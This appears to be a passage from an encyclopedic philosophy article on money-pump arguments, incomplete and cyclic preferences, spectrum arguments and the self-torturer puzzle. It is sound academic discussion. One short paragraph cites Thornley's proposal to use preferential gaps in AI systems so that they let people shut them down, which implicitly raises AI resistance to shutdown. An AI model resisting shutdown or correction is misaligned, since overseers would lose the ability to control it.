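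A resolute agent's safety needs no special proof, because the agent carries out a plan that was acceptable at the start. The theorems show that an agent with incomplete preferences can protect itself by using the rule, however large the decision tree. But they don't show that rationality requires the agent to use the rule, and Gustafsson disputes that it does.

### Keeping what one has

Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, describes a simpler rule: an agent trades only for something it strictly prefers to what it has. The agent needs neither foresight nor a record of past offers. Under this rule, the graduate would keep her law job in the Single-Souring Money Pump and refuse all four offers in the Precaution Money Pump.

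Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, compares such an agent to a committee that must agree unanimously to every change. The graduate could be imagined as a committee of two, one member caring only about pay and the other only about fulfilment. The first vetoes a move from law to poetry, and the second vetoes the reverse. Neither objects to a raise in the current job. Wentworth argues that such a committee can represent any preferences without cycles, although it may need infinitely many members if there are infinitely many options.

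Economists have a similar rule. Gerasimou (2012), in *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice*, describes a version from Truman Bewley and Michael Mandler, in which the agent keeps the status quo unless an alternative is better. Handfield, in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, considers this a reasonable rule of thumb when the values of two options have no common measure.

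Such an agent can appear to have cyclic preferences. Suppose the graduate keeps law when someone offers her poetry. In another year, starting in poetry, she keeps poetry when someone offers her law with an extra dollar. She would always take law with the extra dollar over law without it. If each choice revealed a preference, she would prefer law to poetry, poetry to law with a dollar, and law with a dollar to law. But she never pays to complete this cycle, because she refuses to switch careers in either direction. Mandler (2005), in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice*, argues that intransitive choices can be rational when preferences are incomplete.

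Behavioural economists usually say instead that people's preferences change with what they own. In *Status quo maintenance reconsidered* (2004), Mandler objects that this treats one person as a different agent for every set of possessions, so we can no longer judge whether a decision makes that person better or worse off. We can still judge this if preferences are stable but incomplete. For example, the graduate is worse off paying $50 for a law career than getting it for free, whichever career she is in.

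### The missed bonus

The status quo rule can lead the graduate to miss a better option. Suppose the firm will offer her the old job back with a $50 bonus (A+) if she leaves for poetry. She doesn't prefer poetry to law, so under the rule she stays and ends up with A when she could have had A+.

Thornley's Caprice rule avoids this by making her look ahead. She can't choose law without the bonus while she can still get law with the bonus, so she accepts the fellowship. After that she may stay in poetry or go back to law with the bonus.

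Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that an agent with incomplete preferences can also gain by completing them. Wentworth had written in 2019 that there was nothing inherently wrong with such preferences, but Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, convinced him otherwise. In the paper's example, John and David share a pizza and accept a trade only if both prefer it. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, while David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. Both would trade mushroom for pepperoni, but they can't reach pepperoni through anchovy, because John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni.

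They could agree in advance to give up these vetoes with certain probabilities. Suppose that on 20 of 60 evenings they start with mushroom and can trade it for anchovy, and on the other 40 they start with anchovy and can trade it for pepperoni. If both keep their vetoes, they eat mushroom 20 times and anchovy 40 times. Now suppose John gives up his veto, and a coin toss decides whether David gives up his. On average, they still eat anchovy 40 times, but they eat pepperoni the other 20 times instead of mushroom, and both of them prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

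Wentworth and Lorell argue that we can always find suitable probabilities when an agent prefers one option to another and has no preference between a third option and either of them. Raising the chance that John gives up his veto increases the amount of anchovy, and raising the chance that David gives up his reduces it, so some combination leaves the amount unchanged. When no three options have this pattern, a utility function can represent the preferences, meaning that we can give each option a number so that the agent always prefers the option with the higher number. They conclude that avoiding dominated strategies implies maximizing utility.

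Thornley replies that the argument covers only one way an agent can decide when torn. An agent that foresees the better result and follows Caprice already gets it, so it gains nothing by completing its preferences. An agent that doesn't foresee it won't know it has missed anything, so the loss gives it no reason to change. Petersen similarly points out that the agent in the argument looks only one step ahead and treats what it has as a default.

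Wentworth and Lorell had themselves noticed that it is odd for John and David to ignore the future when they trade but think about it when they sign the contract. This makes sense if the agent doesn't look ahead but its preferences are set by a designer who does, or by a process such as evolution. John and David must also agree about which offers are likely, or there may be no probabilities that suit both.

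Even a designer doesn't always gain by filling a gap in an agent's preferences. Suppose a short-sighted graduate can go into law or poetry, and one of the careers has a bonus available only to people who try the other first. If each career is equally likely to have the bonus, she has an even chance of missing it whichever she chooses. The designer can expect to gain by making her always choose the same career only if they think one is more likely to have the bonus.

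Wentworth mainly replies that agents in the real world often look ahead without knowing which offers will come. Thornley answers that the agent can treat an uncertain future as a gamble. Suppose there is an even chance that the firm will offer the graduate a bonus to return. If she leaves, she will have at most an even chance of law with the bonus, and otherwise she will have poetry. If she prefers either this gamble or her current job, she chooses the one she prefers, and if she is torn between them, neither choice is a loss.

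A critic objected that she should always leave, because leaving can't turn out worse than staying and might turn out better. This treats a gap between two outcomes as if the choice between them didn't matter. The same way of comparing results produced cyclic preferences among the lotteries over law and poetry, so Thornley rejects it. Wentworth and Lorell's argument therefore works for a committee that votes without looking ahead, but doesn't show that a far-sighted agent loses by keeping its gaps.

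### Whether the gaps disappear over time

An agent that remembers what it turned down may lose some freedom with each choice, and after enough choices it might behave as if its preferences were complete. This matters for Thornley's proposal for AI systems that let people shut them down, which relies on preferential gaps. He also admits that an agent with a gap may have no reason to resist filling it, since nothing it would do afterwards looks worse to it now.

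Remembering past options doesn't always make an agent act as if her preferences were complete, however. Suppose the graduate can move between careers for free. She swaps law for poetry, swaps back, and then turns down poetry with an extra dollar. Caprice permits all of this if she knows that no better law job is available. No complete and unchanging preferences explain her behaviour, because she would have taken the dollar if she had been indifferent between law and poetry, and she would not have made both free swaps if she had preferred one of them.

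Petersen calls it "trammelling" when repeated choices shrink the set of permissible options, and argues that this doesn't happen if the agent knows the decision tree from the start. Suppose a hungry and thirsty mule can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there. But that doesn't mean it preferred the hay, since it could just as well have gone to the water.

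Wentworth objected that this "frontloads all the trammelling", because the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen answered that the agent might choose differently if it faced the same options again, so its first choice doesn't reveal a preference. This works as an account of what the agent prefers, but it only partly addresses Wentworth's objection, because Wentworth wanted to know how the agent will act after it has chosen, and the mule is predictable from that point on.

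Trammelling can occur when the agent meets choices it had not imagined. Suppose the graduate turns down a law job with a bonus to take a poetry fellowship, and the firm later unexpectedly offers her the job without the bonus. She is torn between this job and poetry, but she has already turned down a better version of the job, so she has to stay in poetry.

Petersen proves some limits on this effect for decision trees without chance events. If the unexpected choices bring no new results, no trammelling occurs. If they bring new results and preferences are transitive, the agent can still choose freely between options it can't compare, as long as none ranks below any other possible result. For example, the graduate could always choose freely between the best law job and the best poetry post if she were torn between them.

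A further result applies when the options fall into classes, so that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. The agent can then always choose freely among at least as many options as there are classes. But this assumes that comparability is transitive, which excludes many ordinary gaps. Suppose a raise of $100,000 would make the graduate prefer law to poetry. She could then compare law at its usual salary with law after the raise, and law after the raise with poetry. If comparability were transitive, she could also compare law at its usual salary with poetry, and there would be no gap. The result therefore applies to her only if no raise, however large, would make her prefer law to poetry.

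### Yan's three principles

Yan, in *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice*, defends incomplete preferences without requiring any memory. On Yan's view, an agent can pump itself without being less rational than one that doesn't. The argument begins with three principles that each seem plausible:

- **Comparative Money Pump Principle:** if nothing is left to chance, it is less rational to make a series of choices that one knows will end in a worse result than another available series than to make a series that one doesn't know to be worse than any other.
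- **Sequence-Constituent Principle:** if one series is more rational than another, some of the individual choices in it must differ in how rational they are, in a way that favours the more rational series.
- **Rationality-Availability Principle:** if only the value of the options matters, one option can be more rational to choose than another only if some difference between the available options favours it.

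To see why they conflict, suppose the graduate turns down law with a bonus on Monday and takes poetry. On Tuesday she may swap poetry for law without the bonus. The Comparative Money Pump Principle implies that swapping is less rational than keeping poetry. She makes the same choice on Monday either way, so the Sequence-Constituent Principle implies that the difference lies in Tuesday's choice, and that poetry is the more rational option that day.

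Now suppose she had instead turned down poetry with a bonus and taken law. By the same reasoning, law would be the more rational option on Tuesday. But in both cases her options on Tuesday are law and poetry without a bonus. By the Rationality-Availability Principle, neither option can then be more rational than the other, because the difference would have to favour poetry in one case and law in the other.

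Someone could give up the Sequence-Constituent Principle and judge a series of choices separately from the individual choices in it. Yan asks what the graduate should then do on Tuesday if swapping is acceptable as a single choice but completes an irrational series. If there is no overall answer, she is left with conflicting verdicts and no rational way to settle them. If the verdict on the single choice always takes precedence, the verdict on the series never affects what she should do. If the verdict on the series can take precedence, Monday's options affect what is rational on Tuesday, and the Rationality-Availability Principle fails.

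Yan rejects this last possibility as a case of the sunk cost fallacy, and Gustafsson objects to memory for the same reason. The comparison is weaker when the agent is torn. Someone who goes to a concert while ill because she has paid for the ticket makes her evening worse, but a graduate who stays in poetry because of what she turned down on Monday doesn't give up anything she prefers.

Yan accepts that she may use the past to break a tie, just as she might toss a coin, but denies that rationality requires it. *Choices without preferences* (*Psychological Review*, 2025) also supports a more tolerant view of sunk costs. It develops a rational analysis of choice with incomplete preferences and applies it to the sunk cost effect and people's tendency to keep what they have.

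This leaves the Comparative Money Pump Principle, which Yan gives up. Suppose two parents have the same incomplete preferences about their child's education. The first chooses between a law course and a poetry course, and the second decides whether to keep that place or pay a fee to switch. Neither parent can get a result they prefer by changing only their own decision, whatever the other does. Yan concludes that the parents can end up paying for a place they could have had for free without either being less rational, and that the same holds for one person who makes both choices.

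Like Hedden, Yan compares this to the Prisoner's Dilemma. But a prisoner who cooperates gives up something, whereas the second parent could keep the first parent's choice without giving up anything. They could easily avoid the fee, and one person who remembers the first choice could avoid it even more easily. So the loss looks more like a failure than Yan's comparison suggests, even if no rule of rationality forbids it.

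If the question is whether an agent keeps its money, permission to use the past is enough as long as the agent follows Thornley's policy, whether or not rationality requires it to. Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires, and he faults the graduate for leaving the law firm in the first place. If a series of choices is only as rational as the choices in it, he too would have to say that a graduate who returns is no less rational than one who leaves and stays in poetry. He would call both irrational for leaving, while under Yan's principles neither is irrational.

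## The view that "better than" can itself be cyclic

The agents in the earlier examples have cyclic preferences because of their own tastes, such as a sweet tooth or a fondness for academic titles. The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin argue that some cyclic preferences are correct, because A can be better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, all things considered.

Temkin suggests that one thing is better than another when we have most reason to prefer it. If he and Rachels are right, an agent could have cyclic preferences because it judged every pair correctly, and it would face the same money pumps as the agent in the three cities. But if money pumps show that cyclic preferences are irrational, and a rational agent may always prefer what is better, then "better than" cannot be cyclic.

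### The spectrum argument

Rachels (1998) rejects Transitivity for "better than", arguing that one outcome can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third. His best-known example is a spectrum of painful experiences. Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, gives a version with 26 outcomes, A to Z. A is one year of excruciating agony, B is two years of slightly milder pain, C is four years of pain slightly milder still, and the duration keeps doubling. By Z the pain is no worse than a hangnail, but it lasts about 34 million years. In Rachels's own version, quoted in Carlson's *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*, each pain lasts 100 times as long as the one before, and the last goes on for 10^50 years.

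Three premises generate the cycle:

- Making a pain slightly milder but at least twice as long makes it worse.
- A mild pain is better than a year of agony, however long the mild pain lasts.
- A series of slight reductions leads from agony to mild pain.

So A is better than B, B is better than C, and so on down to Z, but Z is better than A. In a parallel spectrum from a year of ecstasy to millions of years of mild pleasure, each step seems an improvement, but the last outcome seems worse than the first.

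Rachels, following Temkin, explains such cycles by saying that different factors can matter in different comparisons. Two neighbouring pains are almost equally intense, so duration decides between them. Agony and a hangnail differ so much in degree that they seem to differ in kind, and duration no longer counts. A cycle couldn't arise if each outcome had its own value and we ranked outcomes by those values, because the ordering of numbers has no cycles. Temkin therefore questions that picture. On his alternative, the Essentially Comparative View, there may be no answer to how good an outcome is by itself, or the answer may not settle how it compares with others.

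Acting on these judgments one at a time can be disastrous. Suppose someone faces Z, the hangnail, and can exchange it for Y, which hurts slightly more but is over in half the time. Y is better, so they accept. They exchange Y for X for the same reason, and after 25 such exchanges they face a year of agony, which they consider far worse than the hangnail.

Temkin takes this kind of problem seriously. He reports Derek Parfit's worry that giving up Transitivity could lead to scepticism about practical reasoning, since whatever we choose, there may be something better that we should have chosen. He doesn't offer a solution. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes his *Rethinking the Good* (2012) as an exploratory book that aims to show how difficult its problems are. By contrast, *Betterness, Spectrum Cases and the Challenge to Transitivity in Axiology* argues that there are several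 ways to settle which option in a spectrum is best overall, none of which depends on whether "better than" is transitive.

The worry matters most to people who want to rank very large and distant outcomes. Yeoh's *Incommensurability and Intransitivity in Longtermism* (2025) uses Temkin's spectrum cases against longtermism, an approach to ethics that gives great weight to the far future. Much longtermist reasoning puts all possible futures on a single scale of welfare and maximizes expected value, but no such scale exists if "better than" is cyclic.

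The enormous durations also weaken the argument, because nobody has experience to draw on when judging them. If the longest pain had to fit into 64 years, the duration could double only six times. Each step would then need a much larger drop in intensity, which would make it less obvious that the longer pain was worse.

### The self-torturer

Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, describes a case that fits into an ordinary lifetime. A person wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, controlled by a dial that runs from 0 (off) to 1,000 in steps of one. At the start of each week he may try out different settings, after which the dial returns to where it was. He may then leave it there or advance it by one setting, and each advance earns him $10,000. He may never turn it back.

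The self-torturer can't feel any difference between neighbouring settings, so every week he seems to have a good reason to advance. But he can feel the difference between distant settings, and the highest ones are so painful that he would gladly give up his fortune to return to 0. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, puts that fortune at $10 million, which would take him a little over 19 years to earn. According to the 1994 reprint of *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, most of us are like him in some way, since we like to eat but also care about our appearance.

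Nobody exploits the self-torturer, and all the money goes to him. His case isn't quite a money pump, because he can't return to where he began. If someone let him turn the dial back to 0 in exchange for all his winnings plus one dollar, he would accept, and after years of pain he would be a dollar poorer than when he started.

As in the three cities, every result ranks below some other, so even stopping at a sensible setting counts as dominated. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, point to a clearer sign that something has gone wrong, which is that the self-torturer would never pick the last setting if he could choose one from the whole dial.

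Looking ahead may not save him. Suppose the offer lasts exactly 1,000 weeks and, like the agent whose road stays open, he can stay put one week and still advance the next. He knows he would advance in every later week, so staying put now would only leave him at 999 instead of 1,000. He therefore advances now too, even though he foresees the agony at 1,000.

In Tenenbaum and Raffman's version, the offer is repeated only if he accepts, so a refusal ends the series. Suppose he prefers the higher of two settings if they are at most 100 apart, and otherwise the lower. From any setting between 900 and 999 he would go on to 1,000. At 899 he would stop, because 1,000 is 101 settings away. From any of the 100 settings below 899 he would go on to 899, and at 798 he would stop again. These stopping points continue down to 91, so he advances from 0 to 91 and collects $910,000 at Quinn's rate of pay.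 Foresight keeps him out of agony here, but where he stops depends on how many settings there are beyond the ones he uses, and if the dial had ten more, he would never start.

### Small differences that add up

Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, reject Quinn's description of the case. They imagine that the self-torturer tries each setting many times, describes how it feels in words such as "slightly painful" and "moderately painful", and counts how often he uses each description. The first and last settings get very different descriptions, so the frequencies must change somewhere between neighbours. For example, he might call one setting moderately painful 3.7% of the time and the next one 4%. They argue that he should treat this as evidence that the higher setting hurts more, and that at some point the extra pain will outweigh the money.

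Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, find a contradiction in Quinn's story. If setting 0 causes no discomfort, and each setting feels exactly like the one before as he moves up the dial, then setting 1,000 causes no discomfort either. The argument holds even if his senses are imperfect. A meter that shows only whole kilovolts misses most small increases, but if the voltage keeps rising, one small increase must change the reading from 0 to 1. Two neighbouring settings may still seem the same when he compares only those two, perhaps because his memory of one blends into the other.

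This is a convincing objection to the idea that no step makes any difference. But Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that the puzzle doesn't depend on that idea. It seems reasonable to accept a large sum for a barely noticeable increase in pain, and also reasonable to prefer poverty to lifelong agony.

One answer is that if he would give up more than $10 million to escape the pain of setting 1,000, then avoiding that pain is worth more than $10,000 per step to him on average, so at least one step was a bad bargain. This assumes that the value of avoiding the whole pain is the sum of the values of avoiding each step's added pain. Rachels and Temkin could reject this assumption, because they think intensity can matter differently when we compare the two ends of the dial.

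Tenenbaum and Raffman also give an example in which all the steps are alike. Suppose each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing lung cancer. If that chance is one in 100,000, someone who smokes 20 a day for 40 years has about a 95% chance of getting lung cancer from smoking. A smoker may think each cigarette is worth the risk but a lifetime of smoking is not. No cigarette is a tipping point, so standard theory seems to allow her only to smoke every cigarette or none. Tenenbaum and Raffman think it is perfectly rational to smoke a few and then quit.

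### Why each step looks like an improvement

Voorhoeve and Binmore suggest that the self-torturer relies on a shortcut that the psychologist Amos Tversky and the economist Ariel Rubinstein have studied. When two options are similar in one respect and clearly different in another, people decide only by the second. Neighbouring settings are similar in pain but $10,000 apart in money, so the self-torturer decides by money at each of the 1,000 steps. Between settings 0 and 1,000, the difference in pain is too large to ignore, and the self-torturer decides by pain.

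The shortcut saves effort and works well in many situations, so Voorhoeve and Binmore don't call it irrational in general. They think using it on the dial is a mistake, because a better method is available. The self-torturer could compare each setting with 0 and put a price on the difference, taking the settings in an order that keeps similar ones apart. Suppose he would need $60,000 to give up the chance of moving to setting 11, but would pay $50,000 to avoid moving to setting 749. Then setting 11 is better. Every setting gets a number this way, so the ranking can't contain a cycle.

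This is useful advice, but it doesn't prove the original judgments wrong. Any method that gives each option a number produces a ranking without cycles, even if "better than" is cyclic. Voorhoeve and Binmore's better argument is that his first ranking depends on how someone presents the options. They recommend that he try several presentations and revise whichever judgments he trusts least.

*Heuristics and biases in a purported counterexample* argues that the same explanation, together with research on how people evaluate episodes of pain, accounts for why our intuitive preferences in Rachels and Temkin's example may form a cycle. This weakens the evidence for the spectrum argument, because we would probably have these intuitions whether or not they were correct.

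### Vagueness

Another reply is that the puzzle resembles the sorites paradox. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else, but if it never did, five grains would be a heap. Most philosophers conclude that the principle that one grain never makes a difference fails somewhere, although where it fails may be unknowable or indeterminate.

Elson argues in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* that the claim "one more step is always worth it" fails in the same way. Tenenbaum and Raffman had denied that the puzzle is a sorites, because the self-torturer is deciding whether a certain increase in pain is worth $10,000, not looking for the last bearable pain. Elson answers that this comparison can be vague too.

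He illustrates this with a precise model in which the money adds 5 units of utility per setting, and the pain subtracts roughly 1.333 raised to the power of the setting. Setting 10 gives the best result, with 50 units from the money and about 18 lost to the pain. Only the steps up to 10 are worth taking, and by setting 16 the pain outweighs all the money. If the values were vague, going on would still stop being worthwhile at some point, but nobody could say exactly where.

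Tenenbaum and Raffman think any such turning point has an unacceptable consequence. Suppose Barry has chronic back pain at exactly that level, and researchers make him a one-time offer of $100,000 for a single injection that will make the pain imperceptibly worse. If the step isn't worth taking on the dial, he should refuse the injection too, which seems absurd.

This objection is less serious than it looks. In Elson's model, moving from setting 10 to setting 11 leaves the self-torturer less than one unit worse off overall, after counting a payment worth five units. Near the turning point, accepting and refusing are almost equally good, so we shouldn't expect a strong intuition that one of them is wrong.

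Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, takes a similar view of spectrum arguments. They differ formally from sorites arguments, but he argues that at least some of them arise from vagueness and that vagueness may often be the most natural diagnosis.

### Gaps along the spectrum

Perhaps some neighbouring pains are incommensurable, so that neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good. An agent who judged them correctly would then have preferential gaps instead of cyclic preferences. Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018), in *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments*, accept that this formally blocks the argument, but they think it has serious drawbacks.

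To see why, suppose Transitivity holds, Z is better than A, and the only gap is between M and N. N is at least as good as Z, Z is better than A, and A is at least as good as M. So N is better than M, which contradicts the assumption that there is a gap between them.

Two gaps would be enough, but any outcome between them would then have to be incommensurable with both A and Z, even though Z is far better than A. An extra dollar doesn't settle the choice for the graduate torn between law and poetry, but here even replacing a year of agony with a hangnail wouldn't settle it. Handfield and Rabinowicz call this radical incommensurability, and they raise a similar problem for replies that appeal to indeterminacy. With more gaps, the comparisons needn't be so extreme, but then more of the original judgments about neighbouring pains are wrong.

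Gaps do have the practical advantage of keeping an agent that follows Thornley's policy from reaching the year of agony. The policy is never to choose something worse than an option the agent has turned down. An agent moving from Z towards A may cross the first gap it meets, but it can't cross the second, because everything beyond that is worse than Z.

Hájek and Rabinowicz propose that some outcomes in a spectrum are only "almost better" than their neighbours, which roughly means that almost all permissible rankings place them higher. They compare the result to Condorcet's paradox, the voting cycle in which three groups of voters rank three options in rotation. With 26 options and 26 rotated rankings, each step round the circle would be an improvement in 25 of the rankings. Every step would therefore look like an improvement, although no single ranking contained a cycle. This explains why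 the cyclic judgments are tempting without treating them as careless.

### Good and bad outcomes

If "better than" is cyclic, we might still hope to avoid bad outcomes when good ones are available. Nebel argues that cycles threaten even this. He combines pleasure and pain in a single spectrum:

| Outcome | Pleasure | Pain |
|---|---|---|
| A | About 100 million years, mild | 1 year of agony |
| B | About 50 million years, slightly stronger | 2 years, slightly milder |
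| Y | 6 years, near ecstasy | About 17 million years, near the mildest |
| Z | 3 years of ecstasy | About 34 million years, mild |

Each outcome seems worse than the one before it, because the pleasure lasts half as long and the pain twice as long. But by Rachels and Temkin's way of judging, A is bad and Z is good. Nebel adds the Badness Principle, which says that anything worse than something bad is also bad. If A is bad, then so is every later outcome, including Z. Anyone who accepts the cycle must therefore reject this principle or deny that the outcomes are good or bad as they seem. Nebel argues that the second option leads to the conclusion that nothing is good or bad.

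Temkin has given a reason to doubt principles of this kind. In a series of heads, each might have many more hairs than the one before but a slightly less even covering, until the final head has a large bald spot. He suggests that each head could be hairier than the one before even though the final head is bald, because different criteria decide whether a head is hairy and which of two heads is hairier. Nebel finds this hard to believe, since whatever makes a head hairier should also count towards its being hairy. He adds that nobody could want one outcome, prefer a second to it, and not want the second.

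He also considers whether "better than" might depend on a point of reference, such as a person's present situation, which would shift as we moved along the spectrum. But the same judgments seem to form a cycle even from a neutral point of view, such as that of someone deciding which of these lives to create.

Nebel admits that he has no decisive argument for the Badness Principle, but it is very plausible, and giving it up would leave little practical guidance. His argument is also a problem for the reply based on gaps, because if a bad outcome can't be incommensurable with one that isn't bad, gaps between neighbours don't stop the badness from spreading to Z. Nebel therefore tentatively prefers vagueness. A slight rise in blood sugar doesn't seem enough to make someone unhealthy when their blood pressure improves a great deal, and a slight change in intensity similarly doesn't seem enough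 to outweigh a large change in duration. But many such trades can add up to a decisive difference.

The philosopher Theron Pummer also defends Transitivity. He accepts that the judgments in spectrum arguments conflict with it, but argues that we have strong independent reasons to reject those judgments taken together.

### Stopping without a best place to stop

Tenenbaum and Raffman try to keep the self-torturer's preferences and still explain why he should stop. They say he has the vague project of living a life relatively free of pain. Writing a book is also a vague project. No particular minute of writing is necessary, so a writer can always read one more newspaper article and still finish the book. But she won't finish if she reads one whenever she would rather read than write.

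On their account, such a project requires only that she do enough over the whole period to finish the book. It permits her, at many moments, to write even if, considering that moment alone, she would prefer to read. Likewise, the self-torturer must stop before the pain ruins his life, and he may stop at any of many settings even though he would prefer the next one. If someone offered him a single step in isolation, he could take it.

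This means that a series of choices can be irrational even though no single choice in it is. Tenenbaum and Raffman accept this, while Gustafsson's Principle of Rational Decomposition rules it out. Their example is an amnesiac who forgets every earlier step and doesn't expect another. He seems rational even if he ends up in agony, but someone who remembers the steps and knows that more will follow does not seem rational. If Tenenbaum and Raffman are right, an agent has to consider more than the options still ahead, contrary to Decision-Tree Separability.

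In a related proposal, Portmore (2012), in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, accepts that advancing always satisfies the self-torturer's preferences better than staying put, but argues that advancing sometimes fails another condition that an act must meet to be what the self-torturer ought to do. Andreou's categories also give the self-torturer a reason to stop, since he can classify the highest settings as terrible even if he prefers each one to the setting before it.

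Even if he is permitted to stop, however, he still has to decide when. He could put off stopping week after week without breaking a rule in any particular week, and by the time he had clearly broken the requirement, he could no longer turn the dial back. White considers this solution incomplete, along with solutions based on keeping to a plan. The two could work together if the self-torturer chose an acceptable setting in advance, such as 50, and stuck to it. He would then have $500,000 and little pain, though he would have to turn down another $10,000 that he still wanted.

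## Whether a loss that profits nobody shows irrationality

The self-torturer ends in agony although nobody has taken anything from him, and the driver in the three cities spends $300 that no trader receives. Whether such losses show that an agent is irrational depends on what a money pump is supposed to prove.

### Danger or symptom

A money pump can be taken to show that cyclic preferences are bad because they can cost the agent money. How bad they are then depends on how likely and how large the loss is. It can also be taken to show that the preferences are faulty whether or not the agent ever loses anything, in which case the loss only makes the fault visible.

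Lewis read Dutch books as symptoms of irrationality. In the passage that Levy quotes, he sets aside the danger of actually losing money because "there aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around". That danger is greater when no exploiter is needed, since options that stay open are much more common than swindlers. But the loss should still be a symptom of irrationality, because a fault in someone's preferences can't depend on who receives the money.

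If the loss is only a symptom, it may be possible to show the fault without any trades, as Gustafsson tried to do in 2013 with Mr. S.'s choice among all three posts. One objection was that preferences hold only between pairs of options, so we don't know what Mr. S. would do if offered all three. Gustafsson answered that we don't need to know, because Mr. S. has to take one of them, and he will prefer another to whichever he takes. Levy replies that this shows only that Mr. S. will choose a post, and that whether he would still prefer another is the point in dispute.

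Piper (2014), in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, agrees that losing money isn't what makes Mr. S. irrational, but argues that a single choice can't contain a cycle. If choices reveal preferences, the post he takes is the one he likes best, and only a further choice could contradict that. This argument is less convincing on Gustafsson's later account, in which a preference is a disposition to rank two options a certain way if one compared them. Mr. S. could have such dispositions about all three pairs of posts before choosing anything.

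Levy's objection is harder to answer, and it gives a reason to use a series of choices even if the loss is only a symptom. In the Upfront Money Pump, the agent only ever chooses between two outcomes, so the argument needs no assumption about how the agent would choose among three.

### What an agent could have kept

Gustafsson bases his arguments on what he calls the Principle of Unexploitability. It concerns an agent that knows the whole decision problem it faces and has exactly one plan that amounts to refusing every offer an exploiter makes. If that plan leaves the agent with X, and another plan leaves it with a souring of X, which it likes less than X, then the principle says it is irrational to follow the second plan.

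Read literally, this doesn't cover the driver, or the tenant who spends an afternoon renewing her lease early, because neither faces an exploiter. A simpler principle would cover both by counting an agent as irrational whenever it knowingly ends with a souring of something it could have had. Gustafsson considers this principle and notes that it would make money pumps much easier to build. Cantwell's case of the three removal firms, which he calls the Three-Way Money Pump, would be enough, since the agent always pays $1 to reach a city that another firm would have taken it to for free.

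But Gustafsson's principle covers only paying for something the agent could have kept. If the agent starts in A and pays to go to B, the principle doesn't apply, because the agent didn't have B to begin with.

### Ever better offers

He doesn't adopt the simpler principle because it would also condemn agents with faultless preferences. In his example, an agent faces an endless series of ever better offers, where refusing one ends the series and accepting them all leads to a fee. An agent who simply prefers more money to less ends up with a souring of another available result whether she stops at some point or goes on forever.

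But rationality doesn't require her to pay the fee. Gustafsson proves this by contradiction. If rationality required her to accept every offer, she would foresee at the first one that accepting would end in the fee and refusing would let her keep what she has, so accepting would be irrational. He also argues that accepting every offer isn't even permissible, because an agent shouldn't choose an option that might lead to something worse than anything the alternative might lead to.

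His tentative advice is to refuse from the start. Any later stopping point would be arbitrary, and when she reached it she would no longer find her reason for stopping there convincing. This is disappointing for someone who could have had a large sum, but she hasn't paid for anything she could have kept.

### Satan's apple

Gustafsson's proof depends on a refusal ending the series. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, describe a case in which a refusal doesn't end it. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces, and Eve decides whether to take each piece, one at a time, faster and faster, so that she finishes within an hour. If she takes only finitely many pieces, she may stay in the Garden. If she takes infinitely many, God expels her. She cares most about staying, and after that about eating as much apple as possible.

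Eve is better off taking each piece, whatever she does about the others. If she takes only finitely many others, one more won't get her expelled. If she takes infinitely many others, she will be expelled anyway, so she is better off with the extra piece. She therefore takes every piece and is expelled from the Garden.

Arntzenius and colleagues reject this reasoning for the case where Eve must choose her whole selection at once. They compare her choice with choosing an outfit for a party. If there are finitely many outfits and one pair of trousers goes best with every combination of the other clothes, the best outfit includes those trousers. With infinitely many outfits, there may be no best one, and then the inference fails. Eve should therefore choose some finite selection, although a larger finite one would always be better.

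If Eve decides piece by piece but can irrevocably commit herself to a plan, she can take a million pieces and stop. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that if she can't commit herself, and is certain that her present choice won't affect her later ones, rationality requires her to take every piece. They compare her to an infinite group of advisers, each responsible for one piece. Each adviser cares only about Eve's interests and can't influence the others, so each should tell her to take the piece. Arntzenius and colleagues hold that such agents suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind."

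An endless series of offers can form a money pump. Suppose a dealer offers someone 50 cents, then 25 cents, then 12.5 cents, and so on forever, all within an hour. She keeps whatever she accepts, but if she accepts infinitely many offers, she owes the dealer $2. Accepting any one offer makes her richer, whatever she does about the others. But the payments total $1, so if she accepts every offer, she ends up $1 poorer. She could have kept her money by refusing them all, or gained almost $1 by accepting only the first ten.

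Gustafsson's proof doesn't help her, because refusing the first offer wouldn't end the series. If she was going to accept the rest anyway, refusing the first would only cost her another 50 cents. She simply prefers more money to less, yet the dealer makes a profit. If Arntzenius and colleagues are right about what she should do, the Principle of Unexploitability can't hold for endless series without implying that this preference is irrational.

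Some philosophers claim that a disaster of this kind doesn't count against a decision rule if it befalls only agents who can't bind themselves to future choices. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that we should reject this claim. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* examines attempts to solve such cases, including appeals to binding, and concludes that if those attempts fail, money-pump arguments are invalid.

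Rabinowicz also questions whether exploitability always proves irrationality, by comparing cyclic preferences with violations of Reflection, roughly the principle that people's confidence in something now should match the confidence they expect to have later. Someone who expects to be overconfident after a few drinks violates it, and a bookmaker who knew this could profit from her, although her present opinions may be sensible. The driver differs because its preferences don't change on the way.

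### Whether the three cities escape the problem

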